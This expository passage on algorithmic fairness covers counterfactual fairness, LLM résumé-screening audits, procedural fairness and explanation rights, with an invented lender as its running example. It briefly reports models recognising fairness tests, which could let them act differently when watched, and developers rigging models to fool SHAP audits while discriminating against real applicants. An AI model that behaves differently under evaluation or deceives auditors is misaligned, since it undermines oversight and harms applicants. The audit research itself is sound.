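Some people who prefer individual measures may instead object to judging a person by facts about a group at all. Binns replies that individual fairness does not avoid this. Once a lender has chosen its facts and its similarity measure, it treats an applicant according to how earlier applicants with similar facts behaved. In effect, everyone with the same file forms a small group. To judge each case entirely on its own, a lender would have to consider whatever was special about it, including circumstances not covered by any form. Binns suggests that people who consider such individual judgment essential should ask whether to use machine learning for the decision at all.

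The philosopher Frederick Schauer is sceptical of this ideal, which he calls "particularised justice". In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), he argues that judgments which look individual also rest on generalisations. A loan officer who meets an applicant and finds her trustworthy is relying on experience of other people who seemed trustworthy. Schauer thinks generalising is unavoidable, so critics of a generalisation need to say what is wrong with that particular one. It might, for instance, have no statistical basis or add to the stigma of an already stigmatised group.

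Benjamin Eidelson, in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), accepts that decision makers may generalise, but thinks that to treat someone as an individual, they should give reasonable weight to available and relevant evidence of how she has shaped her own life. They should also not treat her future choices as though she had no control over them. On this account, a lender may use statistics about late payments, since these concern what the applicant herself has done. The lender fails to treat her as an individual if it ignores her payment record and relies on her neighbourhood's default rate.

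Eidelson's view is more useful to an assessor than the demand to avoid generalisation, which no lender could meet. It also shows a weakness in adding the same amount to every score in a group. Someone in group B who grew up rich gets the same 0.10 as someone who kept up her payments through years of hardship. A lender that can find out about the hardship has better evidence than group membership. Often it can't, and then an adjustment based on the group average may still give a more accurate score than no adjustment.

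### Setting one cut-off

A lender that must apply one cut-off to everyone cannot avoid all of these problems. At the second lender, any cut-off between 0.3 and 0.7 on the original scores leaves the groups' selection rates 43 percentage points apart. Any cut-off also separates people with nearly identical scores, but group fairness does not cause this, because it would happen even with only one group.

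The assessor can reduce the conflict by correcting the records before anyone chooses the cut-off. If clerks gave some borrowers extra time, the lender can apply one deadline to all past payments and recalculate the scores. This correction uses each person's own history and avoids the legal problems of separate cut-offs by race or sex. Suppose it raises every score in group B by 0.10. With the cut-off still at 0.65, the lender approves 21% of group B instead of 7%, and nobody in group A loses a loan to someone with a lower corrected score.

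The selection rates are still 29 points apart. If the corrected scores are accurate, the lender can close the rest of the gap only by approving people in group B who are less likely to repay than some of those refused in group A, or by refusing people in group A whom it now approves. Binns is right that someone who thinks the remaining difference is unjust can adjust the similarity measure further and describe equal rates as individually fair. But that adjustment does not change anyone's chance of repaying, and an applicant refused in group A may reasonably object to being denied a loan to make up for an injustice she did not cause.

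## Testing how the same person would fare in another group

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. This test compares an applicant with a hypothetical version of herself, without needing to find a similar applicant. It requires a separate guess about what each applicant's file would have looked like. A lender that adds points to every score in group B also makes such a guess, but for the whole group, about how their files would have looked under fairer conditions.

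### Infer, change, recompute

The test needs a causal model, which is a set of equations describing how a person's group and unobserved traits produce the facts in the file. Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least $30,000. In thousands of dollars, income is 30 + u in group A and 20 + u in group B. The term u covers everything else that affects earnings, such as skill and effort, and varies in the same way in both groups. An applicant from group B earns 28, so the lender refuses her. The test then has three steps:

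1. Infer her unobserved traits. Since 28 = 20 + u, her u is 8.
2. Change her group from B to A and leave u at 8.
3. Recompute the decision. She would have earned 30 + 8 = 38, and the lender would have approved her.

Under this causal model, the refusal was unfair. In general, for an applicant from group B with details x, the criterion requires

P(D_B = 1 | X = x, G = B) = P(D_A = 1 | X = x, G = B),

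where D_B is the decision in her own group and D_A is the decision with her group set to A and her unobserved traits unchanged. In the example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1.

The lender did not consider her group, but her income already reflected it. Ignoring group membership can even create unfairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to choose them. People of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than others. An insurer that considers only the car's colour overcharges them, but could correct for their preference if it also considered race.

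The lender could comply by deciding on u alone. Approving everyone with u of at least 5 means a cut-off of 35 in group A and 25 in group B, which brings back the legal problems of separate cut-offs. Deciding on u alone also reduces accuracy somewhat. Kusner and colleagues used data on 21,790 American law students to predict first-year grades, and their two counterfactually fair models had typical errors 5% to 6% larger than a model that used all the variables, including race and sex.

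Another difficulty is that the applicant has to repay the loan out of the $28,000 she really earns. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) raises this worry about a business owner whose customers are prejudiced. Silva, who co-wrote the original proposal, suggests that governments or charities could share the risk with the borrower.

### How another causal model reverses the verdict

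The applicant's income of 38 in group A is calculated from the equations, but other equations fit the same data. Suppose everyone in group B lives in a region where wages are $10,000 lower. If they live there for reasons unrelated to their group, changing the applicant's group would not change her region or income, and the lender would still have refused her. If housing discrimination put group B there, changing her group would also change her region, and she would have earned 38. An assessor can look for evidence of why group B lives there.

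Some rival models are impossible to tell apart. Suppose u is distributed symmetrically around zero, so that 20 − u produces the same distribution of incomes in group B as 20 + u. With the minus sign, u would be a trait that raises earnings in one group and lowers them in the other, as assertiveness might for men and women. Earnings in the two groups might also depend on unrelated traits.

| Causal model | What her income of 28 reveals | Her income in group A | Decision in group A |
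|---|---|---|---|
| Group membership lowers income by 10 | u = 8 | 38 | Approved |
| Region lowers income, and group does not affect region | u = 8 | 28 | Refused |
| The same trait helps in group A and hurts in group B | u = −8 | 22 | Refused |
| Unrelated traits matter in each group | Nothing about her earnings in A | Unknown, 30 on average | Approved with probability one half |

Silva points out that no experiment could distinguish a single shared trait from traits that vary with the group, because nobody can observe the same person's income in both groups. The choice between these assumptions still affects the fairness verdict.

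Kusner and colleagues accept that such assumptions are untestable and say that modellers should treat them as provisional. They also mention a method for being approximately fair under several rival models at once. In this example, exact fairness under both 20 + u and 20 − u would be absurd, because the lender would have to treat someone in group B who earns 28 like someone in group B who earns 12.

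A person can also accept the original model but reject the verdict. Bian and You note that counterfactual fairness treats every effect of a protected attribute as illegitimate, while under broader definitions the assessor can permit some of them. If a lender may rely on income regardless of how it arose, the assessor holds income at 28 while changing the group, and the refusal is fair. The assessor then has to defend permitting that effect, as with the choice of department at Berkeley.

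### Whether the criterion reduces to demographic parity

A lender that decides only on u, the applicant's unobserved trait, approves the same share of both groups because u has the same distribution in each. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, generalise this result and also argue the converse, that any rule with equal selection rates is counterfactually fair. They treat the rule's output as the person's unobserved trait. Changing the person's group doesn't change that "trait", so the decision stays the same.

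Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in simple cases. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this for the Berkeley example, assuming no confounding, meaning that the variables have no hidden common cause. But Silva rejects the converse, because calling a rule's output a trait does not make it a fact about the person. If income in group B is really 20 − u, the cut-offs of 35 and 25 still give equal selection rates, but the applicant who earns 28 and gets a loan in group B would have earned 22 and been refused in group A.

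Rosenblatt and Witter anticipate this objection and respond that they consider cases where nobody has specified a causal model, so they may build their own. Their theorem is then correct, but it doesn't establish what would have happened to real applicants. They also report that two simple methods for equalising scores between groups beat three existing methods for counterfactual fairness on several data sets. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because one of the three existing methods just left out race and sex, which Kusner and colleagues had presented as an unfair baseline. Still, if we assume one shared trait, as in the original example, subtracting each group's average income ranks people exactly as u does, and the causal model adds little.

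### Whether race and sex are switches

The second step assumes that someone's group can change while the rest of the person stays the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, call this a mistake about what social groups are. They give the example of a diagram in which being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday Mass and believe in papal infallibility. Mass is part of what makes Catholicism what it is, so if all Catholics went to a Saturday service at a temple instead, Catholicism itself would be different, not just one of its effects. Similarly, they argue, the expectation that men go into mathematics is part of what it means socially to be a man. If low pay is part of what it means to belong to group B, there may be no version of the refused applicant who differs only in her group.

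Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, adds that calling an action discriminatory is partly a moral judgment. A causal test cannot supply that judgment, which requires an account of what the group is and how people ought to treat its members.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that many tests can be run without changing anyone's race. Kohler-Hausmann imagined a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps into the road to let them pass. An anthropologist who studied only the capes would miss the hierarchy. But a good way to test whether people treat Royals differently is to give a Non-Royal a cape and a stick and see whether people step aside. Likewise, we could find out whether authenticity affects a painting's price by listing a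 genuine work as a forgery.

These tests change a signal of a person's group, and they work only if people usually read that signal correctly. In a 2004 experiment, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with names typical of Black or white Americans. They first surveyed people about the names and dropped some, such as Maurice and Jerome, that were disproportionately common among Black Americans but that respondents did not see as Black.

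It can still be unclear what to change about the person. Weinberger discusses a man fired for being married to a man. A woman married to a man would have kept the job, which suggests sex discrimination, but a woman married to a woman would also have lost it. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) quotes the US Supreme Court's 2020 instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The court chose the first comparison, but the instruction alone does not determine what counts as one thing. *What is perceived when race is perceived*, a later statement of the objection, accepts that researchers can test for discrimination if they defend their assumptions about what race is and what fair treatment requires.

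Weinberger's reply works for decisions that respond to a signal, but it covers less than counterfactual fairness does. If an auditor changes only the name on the refused applicant's file, her income stays at 28 and the lender refuses both versions. The lender therefore passes the name test but fails the counterfactual test under the original causal model.

### An early résumé test

Large language models, which process and generate text, have made name tests easier to run, since an auditor can submit one résumé under thousands of names. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes an early example that used 554 résumés, 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, and 80 first names associated with Black or white women or men. Three models converted each text into a list of numbers, and the researchers scored each résumé by how similar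 its list was to the job description's. They then selected the top 10% for each job and tested whether one group appeared significantly more often. They ran 27 tests for each comparison between groups, one for each combination of model and occupation.

| Names compared | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
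| Men and women | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |

(The figures in the top row cannot be shares of exactly 27 tests, since 8.6% of 27 is not a whole number.)

The percentages are shares of tests, so they show how consistently the models favoured a group but not by how much. The white names were also about 5.5 times as common as the Black men's names in a large collection of text. The researchers chose the names to match the US population, which makes the simulation more realistic, but the models may have responded partly to how familiar a name was.

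A later review, *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026), found that 75% of evaluations of hiring tools gave no estimate of variability. Without one, readers cannot tell whether a gap is stable or might disappear with another set of résumés.

### Newer language models

Wilson and Caliskan tested models that measure similarity rather than answer questions. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran one of the largest tests of models that answer questions. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name, and asked whether to advance each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9 points. Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear racial gap. Ten of the 12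 later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training against bias first overcorrected and then improved. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and only one of the models they studied is from before 2024.

Average gaps also understate how often a name matters. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Its gap of 3.0 points implies that it advanced only the Black-named candidate in about 2,180 of these pairs and only the white-named one in about 1,460. Kusner and colleagues warned that an average effect of zero can hide strong discrimination in both directions. Some of these differences may be unrelated to race, since a model might react to any change of name. An auditor can estimate how many by swapping one white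 name for another.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants in sets of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference too small to be significant after that correction.

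To check that their method could detect bias, the researchers added known gaps to the triage rankings. They measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably tell a gap of 0.10 from none. The results are therefore good evidence against large gaps in these tasks, but not against small ones. They also rest on only 12 invented profiles in each field.

The result of such a test can change when the model does something other than accept or reject. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, most of them older, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Each résumé had versions for men and women in six racial or ethnic groups. Every model gave the men's versions higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The men's and women's versions differed in descriptive wording as well as names and pronouns, with men more often described as "decisive"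 and women as "empathetic". When the researchers kept the wording the same, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in four of eight combinations of model and assigned role. Racial differences were less consistent.

Models released since 2024 have not shown the earlier preference for white and male names in simple interview decisions. When they do show a gap, it usually favours Black or female candidates. The most recent models tested show little or no average difference in these decisions, but they may still treat groups differently when estimating salaries or following an employer's own instructions.

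### Proxies left in the text

Removing or swapping the name on a résumé leaves other clues to the person's group. Wilson and Caliskan mention colleges, places and word choice, and note that an Amazon recruiting tool penalised graduates of all-women's colleges. If an auditor put a man's name on such a graduate's résumé, both versions would still be penalised for the college, so comparing them would not reveal the penalty.

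An auditor can change several clues together, as Keita and colleagues did with names, pronouns, memberships and languages. But a language or a membership may be a real qualification, so a different answer would no longer prove that the model responded to race. Models may also fail to infer the intended group from the clues. In a check of 504 versions, four models identified the group almost every time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates, but only 48% of the time for Native American candidates and 8% for white ones, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. Names can suggest social class as well as race, and GPT-3.5's salary estimates were affected by the choice between "Mrs." and "Ms."

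### Prompts unlike real use

A short, artificial prompt may not show how a model behaves in real use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added company names, descriptions of company culture and instructions to accept only the top 10% of candidates to hiring prompts. Interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points in models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to Keita and colleagues, the gaps favoured Black and female candidates. Telling the models to avoid bias had worked in simpler tests but failed here. Altering the models' internal representations of race and sex reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every case.

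Models can also recognise a fairness test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave them four applications that were identical except for names associated with different races, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked later about the purpose of the request, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. This does not prove that they concealed a racial preference, because they also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. But a tie between identical files is weak evidence of how a model ranks real applicants, whose files all differ. When the names were spread across applications of varying quality, the models mentioned a fairness test unprompted only 2% of the time.

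The order of the applications had an effect at least comparable to that of race or sex. The first applicant on the list gained 0.11 places on average, so an auditor who always listed the white applicant first could mistake this advantage for racial bias.

Many employers may use a model to summarise résumés for someone else to judge. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, studied nearly a million such summaries from four models. Changing the name on a résumé had little effect on the facts reported but subtly changed the evaluative language, mainly in the most extreme summaries. In simulated hiring based on these summaries, the changes made decisions less stable without consistently harming one group, so a comparison of average selection rates could miss the effect.

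### Effects that differ by job

In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) varied the job advertisement as well as the candidate. Across six small models, advertisements with words like "competitive" and "decisive" lowered women's scores, while words like "collaborative" and "supportive" partly reversed this effect. The job titles also changed in the main comparison, from posts such as regional director to posts such as patient care coordinator, so the wording alone may not explain the result. The researchers also told the models each candidate's sex outright, which is a stronger cue than a name.

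*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports effects that vary by job even within one model. For a version of Google's Gemini, the effect for Hispanic men was −11.6 in a fraud-related job and +0.8 in human resources. With so many combinations of model, job and group, an auditor should repeat the test before relying on any one difference. Pooling the jobs instead could hide opposite biases, such as a model favouring men for director posts and women for care posts.

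## Evaluating how a decision is reached

Swapping the name on a file can show whether an applicant's group affected the decision, but not whether anyone considered her case properly. Suppose a clerk at the invented lender mixes up two files and refuses an applicant because of someone else's debts. The lender would have refused her under any name. If she would have defaulted, the refusal counts as correct in the lender's error rates. She still seems to have a complaint, because the lender never looked at her own record. Her complaint is about procedural fairness, which concerns how the lender reached its decision rather than what it decided.

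### Perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls distinguished three ways in which a procedure can be related to a just result.

- In perfect procedural justice, we know what a just result looks like and have a procedure that is certain to produce it. If a fair division of a cake means equal slices, we can let one person cut it and take the last slice. Someone who wants as much cake as possible will then cut equal slices.
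- In imperfect procedural justice, we know what a just result looks like but have no sure way to reach it. A criminal court should convict only people who committed the crime, but even a trial that follows every rule can convict an innocent person.
- In pure procedural justice, there is no separate standard for the result. If gamblers make fair bets and nobody cheats, the way the money ends up is fair, whatever it is.

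If good risks should get loans, lending is a case of imperfect procedural justice. Repayment provides a standard separate from the lender's procedure, and the procedure does not always meet that standard, because the lender refuses 140 good risks. Bail is similar if a judge should detain only defendants who would otherwise reoffend or flee. Someone who thinks no forecast can justify detention would reject that standard, and a better procedure would not answer the objection. A lottery for 20 housing vouchers among equally needy families is much closer to pure procedural justice.

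The difference affects how a decision maker can defend a decision. The organiser of the lottery can give a losing family a complete answer by telling them that the draw was fair. When a lender has refused an applicant who would have repaid, following its procedure shows only that the mistake was not careless.

A procedure for deciding loans or bail should be judged by how it reaches its decisions as well as by how many mistakes it makes. For example, a court that convicts a guilty person on forged evidence reaches the right result but still treats the defendant unjustly.

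### Voice, consistency, accuracy and correctability

Psychologists have studied what people want from a procedure apart from a good result. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), John Thibaut and Laurens Walker described experiments with simulated legal disputes. Participants tended to rate a procedure as fairer when the two sides controlled how the evidence was presented, even if they lost. Later researchers called this control "voice". In 1980, Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules for a fair procedure. It should be consistent across people and over time, keep out the decision maker's prejudices and self-interest, use accurate information, allow people to correct mistakes, take account of the concerns of everyone affected, and meet ordinary ethical standards.

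An assessor can check several of these at the lender without opening the model:

| Criterion | What the assessor could check |
|---|---|
| Voice | Whether applicants can explain something in their files, such as a missed payment, before the lender decides |
| Consistency | Whether staff ask everyone for the same documents and apply the same cut-off from month to month |
| Accuracy | How many errors turn up when someone compares a sample of files with the original records |
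| Correctability | How many applicants appeal, how many succeed and how long it takes |

The criteria can conflict. If staff may excuse a missed payment after hearing the reason, articulate applicants could do better than others with equally good reasons. Consistency alone is also not worth much, since a lender can make the same mistake in every case. The Apple Card investigation found that the bank had not broken discrimination law, but that customers had to wait six months before they could appeal, which was a failure of correctability.

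These criteria began as accounts of what people perceive as fair, and perceptions can be mistaken. A lender could invite every applicant to explain their circumstances and then ignore what they wrote. The assessor therefore needs to know whether the explanations ever change a decision.

### Asking people which inputs are fair

Most attempts to put a number on procedural fairness look at the model. The simplest considers only its list of inputs. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, published in 2018, define a model's process fairness as the share of people who think it fair to use every one of its inputs. If U is everyone surveyed, F the set of inputs and U_f the people who accept input f, the measure is

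|⋂ U_f| / |U|, taking the overlap across every f in F.

Suppose the lender surveys 100 people, and 95 accept the use of payment history, 90 accept income and 60 accept age. The score for a model that uses all three is the share of people who accept all three, which is between 45% and 60%, depending on how much the groups of objectors overlap.

People may change their minds when they learn what an input does, so two variants take its effect into account. If an input makes the model more accurate, feature-accuracy fairness counts the people who would accept it for that reason. If an input widens the gap in errors between groups, feature-disparity fairness counts only those who would accept it even so. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues judge an input's effect by comparing a model that uses only that input with one that uses no inputs. The version in Bian and You's survey instead removes the input from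 the full model. The results can differ, for example when a lender has two nearly identical credit scores. Each improves accuracy when used alone, but removing either one from the full model changes almost nothing.

The researchers asked 200 American online workers about nine inputs from the COMPAS data, and another 200 about 30 inputs from records of police stops in New York. For COMPAS, the workers were most willing to accept the use of the current charge and the number of past offences. They were less comfortable with juvenile records, and least comfortable with age, sex and race. Very conservative workers were more accepting of the inputs than very liberal workers, and the very liberal workers' approval fell further when an input increased disparity. Whether an input seems acceptable therefore depends partly on whom the assessor asks, and Bian and You add that people's judgments may change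 over time.

Restricting models to widely accepted inputs reduced their accuracy. In the COMPAS data, age was highly informative but unpopular, and the most accurate models could include it only if the researchers tolerated up to 55% of people objecting to at least one input. But models with high process fairness also had small gaps in error rates between white and non-white people. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues explain that the accepted inputs happened to have little connection with race, and warn that this may not hold elsewhere.

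The pattern also arises because adding an input can never raise a model's process fairness, the share of people who accept all of its inputs. A model with no inputs therefore gets a perfect score. It treats everyone identically, so its error rates are equal across groups, but it is useless. The measure also penalises models with many inputs. If a different 5% of people object to each of a model's 20 inputs, its process fairness is zero, even though 95% of people accept any given input.

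### Comparing what drives the score

In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) criticize the survey approach because a list of inputs does not show how the model uses them. They propose comparing the model's reasons for its decisions about similar people in different groups.

To find those reasons, they use SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs. Suppose the lender's average score is 0.50 and an applicant gets 0.70. Knowing only her income would raise the estimate to 0.60, and knowing only her payment record would raise it to 0.66. Income therefore adds 0.10 if we consider it first and 0.04 if we consider it second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 0.07. Her payment record adds 0.16 if we consider it first and 0.10 if we consider it second, so SHAP assigns it 0.13. Together, the two amounts account for the whole 0.20 difference between her score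 and the lender's average.

The test has three steps:

1. Pick 50 people at random from each group and find the most similar person in the other group for each, which gives 100 pairs.
2. Use SHAP to calculate how much each input contributed to each person's prediction.
3. Compare the two groups' sets of contributions, and calculate how often random relabelling of the groups would produce a difference at least as large.

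The result is a p-value between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues call the model's process unfair if it is 0.05 or less.

The researchers tested this on one artificial and eight real data sets. Models that used only inputs with little connection to sex, race or marital status scored at least 0.94 on eight of the nine. Models they built to be unfair scored 0.012 or less on all nine. The second result is partly circular, because they had used SHAP to confirm that those models were unfair. In a better check, they increased the weight on the protected attribute by hand in simple models, and the score fell as the weight rose.

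Fair processes and equal outcomes did not always occur together. A model trained on the COMPAS data in the ordinary way, with race among its inputs, scored 0.62 on the process test, but its predicted reoffending rates for Black defendants and others differed by 24 percentage points. Wang and colleagues conclude that using an unfair input does not make a process unfair. But a score above 0.05 means only that the test did not detect a difference. In their results, models built to be unfair can pass when the test uses too few pairs, so a lender could improve its score by testing fewer pairs.

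Poor matches cause the opposite mistake. The German Credit data set has 1,000 people, and the researchers first looked for pairs among 200 of them. A model they had designed to be fair scored 0.53. When they searched all 1,000, the pairs were more alike and the score rose to 0.71. They recommend drawing pairs from at least 1,000 people, which the invented lender could do.

Running the same comparison on one input at a time can suggest where a difference comes from. In a census data set with 36 inputs, this flagged between five and six of them on average. About two of those could be false alarms, so an assessor should treat each as a lead to follow up.

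### Equal outcomes, different reasons

In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2025) look for lending models that pass outcome tests but rely on different reasons for different groups, the reverse of the COMPAS result. In their example, a lender approves two applicants with similar finances, one mainly for her credit score and income, the other mainly for his employment history and collateral. Selection rates and error rates would not reveal this difference.

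Their method, counterfactual explanation consistency, matches each person with someone from the other group who had the same recorded outcome and the most similar finances. It then explains both predictions with integrated gradients. This technique starts from a baseline applicant b, moves in a straight line to the real applicant x, and adds up how strongly the model's score f responds to each input j along the way:

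IG_j = (x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j dα, evaluated at b + α(x − b).

Both people in a pair get the same baseline, because a difference between baselines could otherwise look like a difference in treatment. The method rescales each list of contributions to length 1, so that only the relative importance of the inputs matters. The score is half the distance between the two rescaled lists. Identical explanations score 0, opposite ones score 1, and explanations with nothing in common score about 0.71.

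The most relevant results come from American mortgage data for 2024, with white and non-white applicants as the groups. Three models had equalised-odds gaps of only 0.005 or 0.006, yet 51% to 53% of applicants received the same prediction as their match for what the method counted as different reasons. When Popoola and Sheppard trained a model to keep its explanations consistent, this share fell to 1%, and the equalised-odds gap was 0.008. The average inconsistency score fell from about 0.36 to 0.16 in their results table, although their text gives 0.26. In the German Credit data, the share of people with the same prediction as their match but different reasons was higher, at 68% to 92% under the six comparison models. But those models had equalised-odds gaps of 0.135 to 0.339, so they are poor examples of fair outcomes.

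The figure of 51% to 53% depends on the cut-off for counting two explanations as different, which the paper does not give. The method can also find a large difference even when the lender applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose a lender adds up income and payment record, each in standard units. One applicant is 0.1 above the baseline on income and at the baseline on payment record. Her match is at the baseline on income and 0.1 above it on payment record. They are very similar and get the same total, but after rescaling their explanations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the inconsistency score is 0.71. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that differences between matched people can leave some inconsistency, but they expect close matching to keep it small.

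They also suggest that consistent reasoning may lead to fair outcomes without further effort. On German Credit, training for accuracy and consistency alone reduced the equalised-odds gap to exactly zero. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of approvals that are right with the true positive rate, was 0.8235. Because 70% of people in the data set are good risks, a lender that approved everyone would get the same score. The model may therefore have closed the gap by approving everyone.

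### When the explanation misdescribes the model

The survey measure requires only an accurate list of inputs, but the other two methods depend on the quality of the explanations they compare. Wang and colleagues found that SHAP and two gradient-based techniques gave almost the same fairness scores, but they tested this on simple models with one fixed weight per input, where the techniques are most likely to agree. Popoola and Sheppard used only integrated gradients and acknowledge that SHAP might give different results.

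The choice of baseline alone can change an explanation. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) proposes a related training method that explains each prediction twice, once with each group's average member as the baseline, and penalises any difference between the two explanations. Suppose the average income is $50,000 in one group and $55,000 in the other. An applicant who earns $60,000 is $10,000 above one baseline and $5,000 above the other, so before rescaling, income counts for twice as much in one explanation, even if the model treats everyone identically. A shared baseline was meant to avoid this problem.

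A developer can also deliberately deceive SHAP, which tests a model on artificial combinations of inputs. The developer can build a model that recognises these combinations and applies a harmless rule to them, while discriminating against real applicants. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, review several demonstrations that SHAP and similar methods can be fooled, and conclude that explanations produced after the fact cannot certify that a process is fair. An assessor can still use these explanations to find problems. If the lender's model is a short scorecard that assigns points for each fact, it is better to read the scorecard itself.

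### The right to an explanation

Many people think that fairness requires explaining a decision to the applicant as well as to the assessor. Without an explanation, she can't tell whether the lender used the wrong file or what she would have to change to get a different decision. Explanations may also affect whether people trust a system, but a lender could owe an applicant an explanation even if it made her trust the lender less.

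The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, lets people subject to certain automated decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's highest court ruled on what that means in a case from Austria, where a phone company refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. In February 2025, the court ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

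The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data in a concise and intelligible form, according to the judgment as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The customer must be able to tell which of her data the company used. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for example that the lender would have approved her if her debts had been €3,000 lower. If the company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

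The right covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. A credit agency cannot avoid it just because another company makes the final decision. In an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score counts as such a decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it.

This kind of explanation helps with accuracy and correctability, but it does little for consistency. Suppose a lender requires a score of 0.80 from group A and 0.85 from group B. It can truthfully tell an applicant from group B who scored 0.82 that she fell 0.03 short. She would not learn from this explanation that the same score would have got her the loan if she were in group A.

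### Whether it is enough to justify the decision

Some philosophers reply that the applicant does not need to know how the algorithm worked. They distinguish what caused a decision from what makes it correct. Suppose a model refuses someone a loan partly because of her postcode, and the lender can show that the repayments would have taken most of her income. She could judge whether the refusal was right from the repayments, but not from the postcode. On this view, a decision must be justifiable, meaning that someone can show it is correct even if the algorithm reached it in a different way. A second program could write the justification, and a person would check it before accepting the decision.

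This has some appeal when there is a separate standard for the right result, as in lending. It also fits how we treat human decision makers. We usually ask whether a loan officer's stated reasons are sound and whether she applies them to everyone, without trying to find out what she was thinking.

A system could discriminate and still give a plausible reason for each refusal. Cut-offs of 0.85 and 0.80 are each defensible, so the lender that uses both could justify every decision separately. Defenders of justifiability answer that auditors should compare the justifications over time, which would reveal the two standards without anyone inspecting the algorithm.

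That works well for a numerical cut-off, but less well when the reasons are in prose and cite many facts, because any two files are then easy to tell apart. In borderline cases there may be good reasons for either answer, and how the algorithm actually works then determines who gets the loan. If it favours group A in those cases, it is unfair even if each refusal has a sound justification. The lender also cannot show that a single refusal was correct, only that its facts were accurate and that it followed a reasonable policy.

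Under the European court's wording, a company must explain the principles it "actually applied", so it cannot satisfy the law with a justification unrelated to how it produced the score.

### Decisions that may need a human

Another argument is that a human should make some decisions, however accurate and well explained the algorithm is. A judge who sends someone to prison can understand what prison would mean for that person, listen to a plea for mercy and answer for the sentence afterwards. An algorithm cannot take responsibility for rejecting a plea, even if it can process the plea as data. If people are owed a decision from someone who can do these things, using an algorithm instead would wrong them even if it never made a mistake.

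Accepting this argument could cause serious harm. Suppose human judges would wrongly detain 100 people in a year and an algorithm would wrongly detain 60. Insisting on human judges would mean wrongly detaining 40 more people, who might reasonably prefer the algorithm. People can also take responsibility for a rule instead of for each decision, as a bank's credit committee does when it approves a scorecard.

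The argument therefore seems more persuasive for punishment, where condemnation and mercy are part of the decision, than for an ordinary loan, where applicants mostly want a quick, accurate answer.

European law restricts serious decisions made solely by automated means. Where it allows them because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. These rights correspond to the psychologists' criteria of voice and correction. They do little for the person if the reviewer sees only the score or has no authority to change the decision.

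## Evaluating the whole chain of decisions

The hypothetical lender could check every file, listen to applicants and explain each refusal, and still run an unfair process. An assessor who tests only the model will miss the earlier decision about what it should predict, as well as what happens after it returns a score. A loan officer may overrule the score, other lenders may rely on the same model, and a refusal may lead to losses that never appear in the lender's records.

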